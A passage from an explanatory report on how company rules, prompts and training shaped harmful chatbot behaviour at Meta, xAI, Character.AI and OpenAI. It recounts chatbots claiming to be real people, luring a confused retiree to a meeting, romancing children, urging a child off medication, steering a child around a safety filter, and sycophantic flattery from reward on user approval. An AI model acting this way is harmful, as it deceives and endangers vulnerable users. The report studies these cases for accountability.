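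Only rules that rank above such an operator's instructions can protect users from it. OpenAI's red lines, which thezvi also found unchanged, commit the company to not allowing its models to be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. In October 2025 OpenAI added a root-level section, "Respect real-world ties", which operators cannot switch off. It discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance, even when the user thinks of the chatbot as a companion. Some other commitments cover only OpenAI's own products. For example, OpenAI promises ChatGPT users transparency about the important rules behind the model's behaviour, but only encourages operators to do the same.

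Anthropic ranks its instructions less mechanically. *Claude's new constitution* names three "principals" whose wishes Claude must weigh: Anthropic, the operators who build on its model, and the users. It offers heuristics for weighing helpfulness against other values. Anthropic may add guidelines on particular subjects, such as medical advice. It wants Claude to put these guidelines before more general helpfulness, but they should never conflict with the constitution as a whole.

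OpenAI's rules also address engagement, in a section called "No other objectives" that the company added in September 2025. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the section as a commitment to optimise replies for user benefit and "not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". The commitment covers OpenAI's own aims, so an operator who told the model to prolong every chat would not obviously violate it, though the rule on real-world ties might still apply. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude is central to its own commercial success.

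Meta and xAI develop and operate their own chatbots, so they have no supplier's rules to follow and set the limits themselves.

### Meta's content standards

In August 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz described an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It defined which replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they built and trained Meta's AI products, including the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. These rules were written for the people who shaped the model, rather than as a system prompt for the model to read. Such rules can still affect the model's behaviour, because a contractor who rates replies by them has no reason to mark down a reply that the rules permit.

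The standards permitted a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They included sample replies for romantic role play with a minor, but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also permitted false medical information, because no Meta policy required information to be accurate. According to a note in the document, acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

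According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. Meta confirmed it was authentic. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that the passages on children "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He said the company's policies prohibited both content that sexualises children and sexualised role play between adults and minors, but conceded that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta kept the provisions that allowed false information and romantic role play with adults, and declined to release the revised text.

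Stone's answer implies that Meta had two contradictory sets of rules. That can happen in a large company, and a signature on 200 pages does not prove that the signatory read every example. But a drafting slip seems unlikely, because somebody wrote sample replies and chose an age at which one restriction began. In *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots*, US senator Ed Markey took the fact that Meta revised the rules only under outside scrutiny as evidence that it had no regard for child safety. The timing would also fit if senior managers had never noticed the passages, but either way, the people who wrote the standards and applied them knew what the standards allowed.

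The standards alone do not show why Meta allowed it, and carelessness is one possibility. The evidence of a commercial motive comes from people who worked on the products. A second article, *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), reported that current and former employees thought the policies reflected Meta's emphasis on boosting engagement. Two of them said that in 2024 meetings the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had scolded product managers for moving too cautiously on digital companions and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this. Both sources are anonymous, so the claim needs support from documents. If it is accurate, Meta's leadership saw safety restrictions as an obstacle to making a product people would want to use.

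### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

The same article described Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired cook in New Jersey who had never fully recovered his mental focus after a stroke in 2017 and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. In March 2025 he was exchanging messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot that introduced itself as an older sister and confidante. Meta had created this character itself, although users create most of the characters on its platforms from a template.

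His family gave Reuters the transcript, which is about a thousand words long. Wongbandue told the chatbot about his stroke and said he was confused. He never asked for romantic role play. The chatbot claimed to have feelings for him beyond sisterly love and proposed a meeting. He repeatedly asked whether it was real, and it assured him that it was. It then gave him a street address and a door code in New York. On 25 March, after his family had tried all day to keep him at home, he set off in the dark to catch a train, fell near a car park and injured his head and neck. He died three days later. Meta declined to comment on his death or to say why it allows chatbots to claim to be real people.

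The chat did contain warnings. A notice at the top said that the messages were generated by AI, but the first few replies pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" also appeared in small type under the character's name. Beside the name was a blue check mark, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic. Meta designed all of these features, and a confused man could easily have taken the check mark as confirmation that Billie existed.

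The replies are harder to trace. Meta's standards allowed romance with adults, so the flirtation did not break the company's rules. Reuters found nothing in the standards about chatbots that claim to be real or suggest meeting in person. Meta had not forbidden those replies, but there is no sign that anyone had asked for them either. It is hard to see what Meta could gain from a false address, because a user who went there would discover the deception. A model playing a woman in love may invent an address when asked for one, as part of the role.

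Four months after the death, a Reuters reporter chatted with Billie and other Meta personas. They routinely offered themselves as love interests unless he firmly rebuffed them, often suggested meeting unprompted, and assured him that they were real. Because several characters behaved this way, the cause is more likely to be something they shared, perhaps the underlying model's training or a common instruction, than a line in Billie's own prompt. Meta controlled both the training and the instructions. The invitations were a side effect of its staff's request if they had asked for forward, flirtatious characters. If they had asked only for friendly ones, the model had learned a behavior that nobody intended and that the rules did nothing to stop.

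Wongbandue's daughter Julie accepted that a chatbot might tell her father what he wanted to hear, but asked why it had to lie about being real. A Meta rule requiring chatbots to say they were AI might not have stopped the flirting, but it would have made the chatbot's claims to be real a clear breach of the company's standards.

### xAI's instructions for Ani

Elon Musk's company xAI released "companions" for its chatbot Grok in July 2025. The best known is Ani, an animated young woman in a black dress. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* reports that the companions came with a paid subscription called SuperGrok. Know Your Meme's *Grok Ani AI Companion* reports that on the day of the announcement, an X user posted what they claimed were Ani's instructions, which described her as the Grok user's "CRAZY IN LOVE girlfriend".

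*Grok Companion Ani*, TechDevNotes' copy of the prompt, describes Ani as "extremely jealous and possessive" and as being in a "committed, codependent relationship" with the user. Baoyu's copy, *xAI Ani System Prompt*, adds that she comes from a small town, had a dog as a child and dislikes small talk that goes nowhere. MediaPost, which treated the instructions as xAI's, reported that they also included a direction to initiate sexual content.

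These copies are unofficial, but they gained some credibility when Grok's own website exposed the prompts for several personas, including Ani, as 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported. The prompt for another persona, a conspiracy theorist, included the instruction to "Keep the human engaged by asking follow up questions when appropriate". For this persona, at least, someone had written instructions to ask the constant questions that some users resent.

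A journalist who tested Ani for Tom's Guide's *I tried Grok's new companion feature* left the app for a while and came back to the remark that time moves slowly "when you're not here". The line resembles the farewell replies in which companions claimed to suffer. De Freitas and colleagues could not establish the cause of those replies, but if the copies of Ani's prompt are accurate, the model was following instructions that describe her as a codependent girlfriend.

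Ani is therefore closer to Alder's chatbot than anything else in the public record of these companies, although the comparison depends on what xAI hoped to gain. xAI sells subscriptions, so it has a reason to want attached customers, and a jealous character may help to attach them. But adults also pay for melodrama in films and novels, and many of Ani's subscribers presumably know what they are getting. This defence is much weaker for a lonely user who stops seeing friends because the character objects to them than for a user who wants a story. The prompt shows what both were exposed to, but only evidence from users could show how many it harmed.

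Ani's prompt might have less effect on another developer's model. An OpenAI model that obeyed the rule on real-world ties would have to tone down the possessiveness, because a root rule outranks an operator's prompt. Running the prompt on models from several developers would show how much protection such rules give in practice.

### Grok's extremist posts in July 2025

On 8 July 2025, a week before Ani's release, xAI's instructions to its main chatbot, Grok, led it to post antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, some unprompted, on X, where it has an account that replies publicly to users' posts. It also called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had not wanted this behaviour, and it took Grok offline that evening and later apologised.

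Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code upstream of the chatbot unexpectedly restored a set of old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see which of them matter, and identified three harmful lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another read: "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third began: "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) posted the same passage from xAI's statement.

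xAI said the lines had steered Grok to ignore its core values in some circumstances "in order to make the response engaging to the user". They had also led it to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

Somebody at xAI wrote those lines to make the chatbot lively and human-sounding. By the company's account, nobody meant them to be active in July or wanted the posts, so xAI was not knowingly running a dangerous prompt. The case shows how a fairly ordinary instruction about tone can lead to behaviour its writer would have rejected. The instruction to reflect a user's tone would be just as risky in a private conversation. A chatbot that followed it with the man who was watching his neighbours' windows would sound as alarmed as he did.

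Grok failed partly because it ranked its instructions wrongly. Post-training is supposed to teach a model which instructions matter more. Under OpenAI's scheme, a request for an engaging style could never override a root rule, and other people's posts quoted in a thread would have no authority. In Grok, a style instruction overrode what xAI called its core values, and strangers' posts in effect set the tone of its replies.

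xAI's diagnosis was incomplete. Wccftech's *Grok meltdown xAI apologizes after 16 hour rampage echoing extremist posts* quotes the company's claim that the root cause was "independent of the underlying language model". The update may well have left the model unchanged, but removing the three lines from the prompt shows only that this particular model misbehaved with them and stopped without them. None of the lines mentions Hitler. Another model might have answered the same threads with harmless jokes, in which case both the prompt and the model were necessary for the result. Musk's first explanation, on 9 July, was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which comes closer to describing a disposition of the model.

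xAI also had an interest in blaming old code. As Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported, the company had changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". That change was deliberate, and it resembles the first of the three lines without being one of them. Czopek thought that Grok's training and the material it draws on had probably contributed as well. xAI published its new system prompt afterwards, which lets outsiders read the current instructions but not repeat the ablations on the version that failed.

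On the evidence so far, the incident was a foreseeable side effect, since anyone who had read the replies on X could have guessed what a chatbot would pick up by imitating them. If an internal warning came to light, it would show that the company did foresee it.

### Orders, permissions and prohibitions

Some written rules are better evidence of a company's intent than others. An order to be jealous, if authentic, is strong evidence that somebody wanted the chatbot to act jealous. Meta's permission for romantic talk with children is evidence that the company accepted such talk, but showing that anyone sought it takes testimony or internal messages. A prohibition is the weakest evidence, because the company may not have meant it or, like Birch, may have failed to enforce it.

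OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that its later GPT-5 models score in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance with the text-only parts of the Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave. A model could reach that average by doing well on most rules while still failing users in distress. When OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026, it said its models did not yet fully reflect the document.

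In March 2026 OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced "teaser-style phrasing", such as telling users they would never believe what came next. In the farewell experiment, hints of this kind kept people talking longest. OpenAI had committed in writing six months before the update not to pursue non-beneficial time on site. Perhaps raters or users liked the teasers and training rewarded them, or perhaps the model copied them from the many web pages that use them. OpenAI gave no cause in the release note. The commitment makes it less likely that OpenAI ordered the teasers, but the company's training signals could still have encouraged them.

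We also can't tell from a rule what the model would have done without it. Meta's chatbots may have learned to flirt because the company permitted it, or they may have learned it from fiction, and the permissions only kept raters from correcting it. Meta could replay Wongbandue's side of the conversation to the same model without Billie's instructions. If the model still produced the invitations, the next step would be to check how Meta's contractors rated similar replies.

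## Characters written by users: Character.AI and the Garcia case

Meta's staff created Big sis Billie, and someone at xAI apparently wrote Ani's jealousy into her prompt. On Character.AI, users write the characters, so the user who wrote a character is a possible source of a harmful reply, along with the company and the model. This third possible source matters in the best-known chatbot lawsuit, which Megan Garcia brought after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide.

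### How a character is made

Suppose a user wants to talk to a strict fencing master. Serokell's *How Does Character.AI Work?* explains that she clicks "Create", types a name, adds a picture and writes the greeting that opens every chat. She can stop there, and *Character Book*, Character.AI's guide for creators, says this quick version takes less than a minute. She can also add a description and a definition, a field for sample dialogues that, according to Techopedia, teach the character how to respond. For example, she might write exchanges in which the master mocks a pupil's footwork and then grudgingly praises it. Finally, she makes the character public, private or available only by link.

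When somebody writes to the fencing master, Character.AI's software assembles a prompt that contains more than the author's text. Groeneveld's *Prompt Design at Character.AI*, a post from the company, lists the other inputs: the type of chat, the user's attributes and self-description, pinned memories, the conversation so far and any experiments the company is running. Character.AI controls the template that combines them. Two people could therefore open the same character on the same evening and get versions with different instructions, without the author knowing.

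The model has to supply whatever the author left out. None of the three sample dialogues covers a pupil telling the fencing master that he hasn't eaten for two days, so the reply depends on what the model learned in training about stern teachers and people in trouble. *Character Book* warns authors that a character built for a word game may drop the game and follow the user's lead.

Users also influence later replies. According to nft now, they can rate a reply from one to four stars, and *Character Book* says this feedback slowly changes how a character responds. Blockchain News reports that the company also trained its own Kaiju models with reinforcement learning based on user feedback. If enough users like it when a fencing master flirts, the character may become more flirtatious, even if its author wrote only about fencing.

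Character.AI originally trained its own models. In August 2024 it announced that it would make greater use of other companies' models and put more resources into post-training (quoted in Willison, 2024). Setzer had died by then, so the replies he read probably came from a model that Character.AI had trained itself. That would make the company both the model's developer and its operator.

### Sewell Setzer and his mother's lawsuit

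According to the complaint, as summarised in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Setzer began using the app shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023. He died less than a year later. Garcia alleged that he became dependent on the app, slept badly, grew depressed and fell behind at school. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (Goldman, 2025) describes the allegation that he fell in love with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Goldman, a law professor, thinks Setzer arguably took her replies as encouragement to end his life.

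Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google in October 2024. Her complaint was mostly about the app, regardless of who had written the character. *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025) lists the alleged design defects: the characters had human mannerisms, the company did not confirm users' ages, and users could neither exclude indecent content nor report problems. The app displayed a small warning that everything the characters said was made up, but Garcia called it ineffective. She argued that Character.AI could have programmed the app not to abuse children but failed to do so because of a "desperate need for users", in the words of Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*.

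That is an allegation of company incentive misalignment, and the complaint also described how the company would profit. Character.AI allegedly collected Setzer's subscription fees and personal data, then used the data to hold his attention and collect more data for its models. The data is important because fees alone are a weak motive for a company that, by Sacra's estimate, earns about $1.50 per user per year. Conversations may be worth more than that as training material. In her Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) also objected to a memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

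Garcia made a different argument about Google, whose engineers, she alleged, had first built the underlying model. According to Goldman, she pointed to Google's decision in 2021 not to release it, after employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a language model's text. If the allegation is true, their warning resembles the one from Cedar's researcher. The employees foresaw that people might take a chatbot's words too seriously, but not what the chatbot would say.

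Character.AI moved to dismiss the suit in January 2025. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) quotes the motion's main argument, that the First Amendment bars tort claims against media and technology companies over allegedly harmful speech. The company relied on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. The Free Speech Center reported that the company's lawyers warned of a "chilling effect" on the AI industry and that the company said it cared deeply about users' safety. Google argued that the complaint did not identify any proprietary Google component in the app or show that Google had helped to integrate one.

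### What Judge Conway decided

On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. At this stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim, so she made no finding about why Setzer died.

She wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the model's output is speech. This left open whether chatbots have free-speech protection, though people have often summarised it as a ruling that they have none. She also accepted that Character.AI could assert its users' right to receive speech. Goldman's view is that words strung together are plainly speech and the only real question is who the speaker is.

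On product liability, Conway treated the app as a product only where the claims arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She reasoned that Setzer's harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". An effective age check, for example, might have kept a 14-year-old out, whether the replies came from the company's wishes, the character's author or a disposition of the model. Her reasoning therefore does not establish why the model answered as it did.

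The division between app and expression does not match the one between company and model. A missing age check is clearly a company design choice, but a character's human mannerisms could come from a company instruction, the character author's sample dialogue or the novels in the training data. Goldman calls the division between app and expression illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and the mannerisms illustrate his point. Garcia's lawyers went further than the judge, saying in Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) that the core issue was whether the language model itself was defective.

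Conway also allowed claims that Google was liable as a component maker and had aided Character.AI, because the 2021 episode made it plausible that Google knew the product was defective. Goldman objects that either company may have fixed the problem since then, which the judge could not consider at that stage. MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025) reported that Conway dismissed the claims against Google's parent, Alphabet, and also dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress because the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough.

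The parties settled without a trial, which might have brought out Character.AI's training records, ratings and internal messages. ABC 17 News reported that a court filing of 7 January 2026 showed Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google, and that the defendants had also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not public at the time. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, described it as an agreement "in principle". According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. The settlement does not establish what caused the harm, because companies settle both to avoid damaging verdicts and to save money on cases they could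 win, and families may settle to avoid years of litigation.

### Tests with accounts registered to children

Outsiders can at least observe how the characters treat a child. For *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action and its partner Heat Initiative had adult researchers pose as five children aged 12 to 15. For each child, they picked ten characters that matched the child's interests and had at least 5,000 interactions. They talked to each character for 15 minutes and gave the child's age within the first five minutes. They then talked for 30 to 60 minutes with each of the 26 characters that had offered ideas and asked questions.

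The researchers logged 669 harmful replies in about 50 hours. They classified 296 as grooming or sexual exploitation, 173 as emotional manipulation, 98 as violence or harm to self or others, 58 as mental health risks, and 44 as racism or hate speech.

These counts are a poor guide to how often a real child would get such replies. The researchers dropped the dullest characters after the first round and sometimes raised sensitive subjects themselves. Their broad categories included excessive praise and "mimicking human connection", which almost any friendly character does. They did not compare the results with those from accounts registered to adults, so the test cannot show whether the characters treated children differently. But some replies were harmful by any standard, and they came from characters of very different kinds.

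| Character | What its name or premise suggests | Reply to a supposed child | Likely main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enticed Stepsister | An infatuated adult | Entered a romance with a 14-year-old | The author's premise, which the platform made available to a child's account |
| Eeyore | A gloomy donkey from a children's book | Told a lonely 13-year-old that her friends had come to her party to mock her | The model, playing gloom faithfully without allowing for a sad child |
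| Rey | A *Star Wars* heroine | Advised a 13-year-old to stop taking prescribed antidepressants | The model, since nothing in the role calls for it |
| Your Homework Helper | A tutor | Agreed to pose as a school friend so that a 14-year-old's parents wouldn't worry | The model, following the tester's suggestion |

Harmful replies thus came both from characters written to be suggestive and from apparently harmless ones. The report gives no totals for the two groups. It describes 16 example conversations in detail, and only two involve a character whose name indicates a romantic role. However, a name does not show how a character was defined, and the report does not reproduce the definitions. The user who wrote the art teacher character, for example, may have scripted it to profess romantic feelings for a 12-year-old, as it did.

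Responsibility for Eeyore's reply is particularly hard to assign. The character's author chose a familiar, pessimistic donkey who is harmless in a story, and a model that plays him well will suspect the worst of people. The mistake was staying in character after a child had said she felt sad all the time, when a decent adult playing Eeyore would have dropped the act. Training can teach a model when to do that, so the fault lies with the model or the company that trained it, even though no one had asked for cruelty.

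Some behaviour appeared across unrelated characters. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician who advised on the study, noted that almost every companion claimed to be real. It is unlikely that so many users scripted the same lie. The cause was probably something the characters shared, such as the model or a company instruction to stay in role. One supposed autism therapist claimed to be a real person with years of training and a degree in economics. A model improvising a life story could easily produce an economics degree, whereas a user inventing a therapist would probably have chosen psychology.

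The company's filters blocked several sexual replies, which suggests that it did not want them. After one message was blocked, a character described as a 21-year-old artist urged the supposed 12-year-old to move to a "private chat", although the chat was already private. It is hard to believe that anyone at Character.AI wanted a character to coax a child around the company's filter. The filter also did harm. When the therapist asked one tester her age, the filter stopped her from typing "13", an answer that should have made the model more careful.

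The messages urging testers to return are better evidence of company design, as are the pop-ups in other companion apps. When the testers took breaks, many characters sent notifications, and the art teacher's chat led to several emails. Even the adult researchers said they felt somewhat compelled to continue longer than they had intended.

Common Sense Media, which rates technology for families, repeatedly elicited harmful advice from Character.AI's characters in tests. The tests show what the characters can be led to do, but they are weaker evidence of how the characters will reply to a child who is not looking for trouble.

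### The end of open-ended chat for minors

In late 2025 Character.AI moved to end open-ended chat for users under 18. Hwb, a Welsh government education site, said they could still use "Stories", guided narratives in which the user makes decisions for the characters. Hwb noted at the time that users entered their own date of birth and could easily give a false one. In January 2026 the company told reporters that it had removed open-ended chat for minors in the United States, and that this went "much further than the law requires".

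The change shows that Character.AI had always been able to decide whether children talked freely to its characters, but not why it had let them. Managers may have valued the young users, as Garcia alleged, or believed that filters would be enough and then lost confidence in them. The company may have removed the whole format because it could not make its model reliably safe for children, or because it was facing lawsuits and wanted to limit its exposure.

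### Suits by Kentucky and Pennsylvania

Litigation continued after the restriction. On 8 January 2026, a day after the settlement filing, Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). A month earlier, 42 attorneys general had asked more than a dozen technology companies for stronger safeguards against sycophancy and delusional outputs.

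Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, alleges that the chatbot "preys upon children's inability to distinguish between real and artificial 'friends'" (Kentucky Lantern, *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth*, 2026). *Kentucky Enforcement Action Against Character .AI*, a summary by the law firm Kilpatrick, also lists claims over children's data, privacy and unjust enrichment. The state wants at least $2,000 per violation and a court order against deceptive practices. According to Legal Reader, Character.AI said it was reviewing the allegations and that users' safety was its highest priority.

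Pennsylvania followed with a lawsuit in May 2026, accusing the company's chatbots of violating the state's medical licensing rules, according to Michigan Public's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor* (2026). Both suits were still new, and Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) discussed Kentucky's complaint as a model for other states.

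Pennsylvania's accusation depends partly on who presented a character as a doctor. The user who wrote the character can put the title in its name, and the model can invent qualifications when a user asks. Garcia's complaint had also cited characters labelled as therapists with expertise in particular treatments. Goldman thought such labels were closer to gameplay than to marketing. That view is fair for an adult acting out a scene, but much less fair for a child who asks for help and is told the therapist is real.

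### Whether the user's authorship clears the company

Character.AI could argue that it provides the platform and users write the characters. This argument has some force for a character like Enticed Stepsister, whose author chose the premise. According to ParentsTogether, the site has 18 million characters, more than any staff could read.

Character.AI could have reviewed popular characters first instead of reading every one. Every character in the test had at least 5,000 interactions. Chai was already screening new characters automatically in 2023. When ParentsTogether's researchers published their own character on Character.AI, it was available immediately, with no sign of a safety review. The company also decided which characters to show on its home page, which to return in a search and which could send notifications to a child.

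These decisions can shape behaviour even if nobody writes a harmful instruction. A site that ranked millions of characters by how long users spent with them would tend to promote the clingy ones. An investigator would therefore want to see the ranking rule as well as the characters' definitions. If staff knew the rule promoted clingy characters and kept it to increase growth, that would be company incentive misalignment, regardless of who wrote the characters.

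The defence is much weaker for Rey or the homework tutor. Unless their definitions contain something their names do not suggest, users supplied a heroine and a tutor, and the harmful advice came from the model. This does not show whether Character.AI rewarded such replies in training or tried and failed to prevent them.

In American law, Section 230 protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that another person provided, according to the Congressional Research Service. A greeting written by a user fits that description well, but a reply generated by the company's model fits it much less naturally, because the user who wrote the character may never have imagined that reply.

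The free-speech argument can also undermine the claim that users wrote the words. The *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) from FIRE, a free-speech group, argues that developers make expressive decisions when they train a model and that its output conveys their expression. A company that accepted this argument would struggle to attribute the same output to a user who had filled in a form to create a character. In Garcia's case, Character.AI relied on its users' right to receive the words, which let it avoid saying whose they were, and it settled before a court had to decide.

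## OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

Character.AI's settlement kept its training records and internal messages out of court. Outsiders know much more about OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It published two postmortems on how it had trained and tested the model, and in November the New York Times reported employees' accounts of the decision to release the update. ChatGPT was a general assistant with 500 million weekly users, so OpenAI had less obvious reason than Replika or Character.AI to want users attached to it.

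### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI later wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

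Staff monitored the update over the weekend, and by Sunday they had enough evidence to justify withdrawing it. Late that night they changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April they began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback and found changes that might explain the flattery. OpenAI says its emergency prompt removed much of the harm, but this doesn't show that the old prompt caused it, because an instruction not to flatter can also suppress a habit learned in training. Running the withdrawn model with its predecessor's prompt would be a better test. In both postmortems, OpenAI attributes the flattery to training.

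### How a reward for approval can favour flattery

OpenAI published its first postmortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days of the rollback. The company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. As a result, GPT‑4o gave replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

In its second, more specific postmortem, dated 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the update had combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

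An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a company scores each reply from 0 to 1 for quality and for users' approval, then combines the scores, with a weight of w on approval and 1 − w on quality. A user asks what the chatbot thinks of a weak business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on quality and 0.4 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. Their totals are:

- Candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w
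- Flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

The totals are equal when 0.8w = 0.3, so flattery wins once w exceeds 0.375.

| Weight on approval (w) | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Reply that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 | Candid |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.62 | Candid |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.66 | Flattering |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 | Flattering |

In this example, training produces flattery even though nobody asked for it. Flattering replies need to score only slightly higher than other replies, because training repeats the comparison many times and makes the higher-scoring kind of reply a little more likely each time.

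The example also shows how two changes that each look harmless can do damage together. If w starts at 0.2 and each change adds 0.1, the candid reply still wins after either change alone but loses after both. OpenAI's early assessment was similar in that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually, but together they may have made the model sycophantic.

The outcome depends heavily on how much the quality score penalises flattery. If the flattering reply had scored 0.75 on quality instead of 0.5, it would have won with any weight above about 0.09. A grader that is good at checking facts and code may take few points off a warm reply to someone who believes he has overturned physics, so even a slight reward for approval could favour the wrong answer.

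Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate them. Those evaluators included ChatGPT's users, because OpenAI trained the model on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's account implies that the model correctly learned a bad target the company had chosen. OpenAI could check this by scoring the flattering replies with the reward signals it used in April.

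Memory may also have contributed, as OpenAI acknowledged, perhaps because a chatbot that remembers a user's theories and grievances has more to agree with.

### What the tests missed

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions. These covered maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, although they also covered high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. Tests for malicious use were unlikely to catch the flattery, because a user who wants praise for a business plan isn't malicious.

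OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before launching models. The company had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance and mirroring (a model's tendency to reflect the user's mood or views), but their work was not yet part of the launch process. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

The clearest warning came from staff who talked to the model at length, some of whom said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether a few subjective impressions justified holding back an update with good results. It released the update, citing the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

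OpenAI was well able to build a sycophancy test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022 and that OpenAI was already working on such tests. By the time VentureBeat covered the rollback, an outside developer, Tim Duffy, had created a benchmark called syco-bench. OpenAI's delay therefore seems to have been a matter of priorities. But the usual tests of whether a model praises bad ideas might still have missed a chatbot that gradually confirmed a delusion over several hours.

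### The versions called HH and GG

For their New York Times account, Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. They report that engineers made many versions of the April update with slightly different training recipes, then gave a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety to some users in an A/B test. A version known internally as HH won. According to four employees, users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

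By then the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure for Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, and his product team. OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track usage, which Turley recalled was controversial. Until then, OpenAI had judged its work by how impressive its researchers' demonstrations were, and some of his colleagues did not see why usage mattered.

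HH still had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team told the reporters that HH had seemed off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. The team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy, according to three employees, but OpenAI released HH anyway.

This is hard to reconcile with the second postmortem, in which OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. The newspaper implies that the Slack channel existed before the release, but gives no date. Perhaps the team was discussing GPT-4o in general and never recorded sycophancy as a finding about HH. If the messages from before 24 April describe HH as sycophantic, OpenAI understated what it knew in the postmortem.

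The two accounts also describe the A/B test differently. OpenAI wrote that users liked the model, whereas the employees said that users also came back more often. The postmortem lists "usage patterns" among the things A/B tests measure, but its explanation of the decision doesn't mention return visits.

The rollback restored GG, a version from late March. OpenAI described GG's responses as "more balanced", which they probably were compared with HH. But Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of those updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt of the model that stayed in use, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the company's safety tests of GPT-5.

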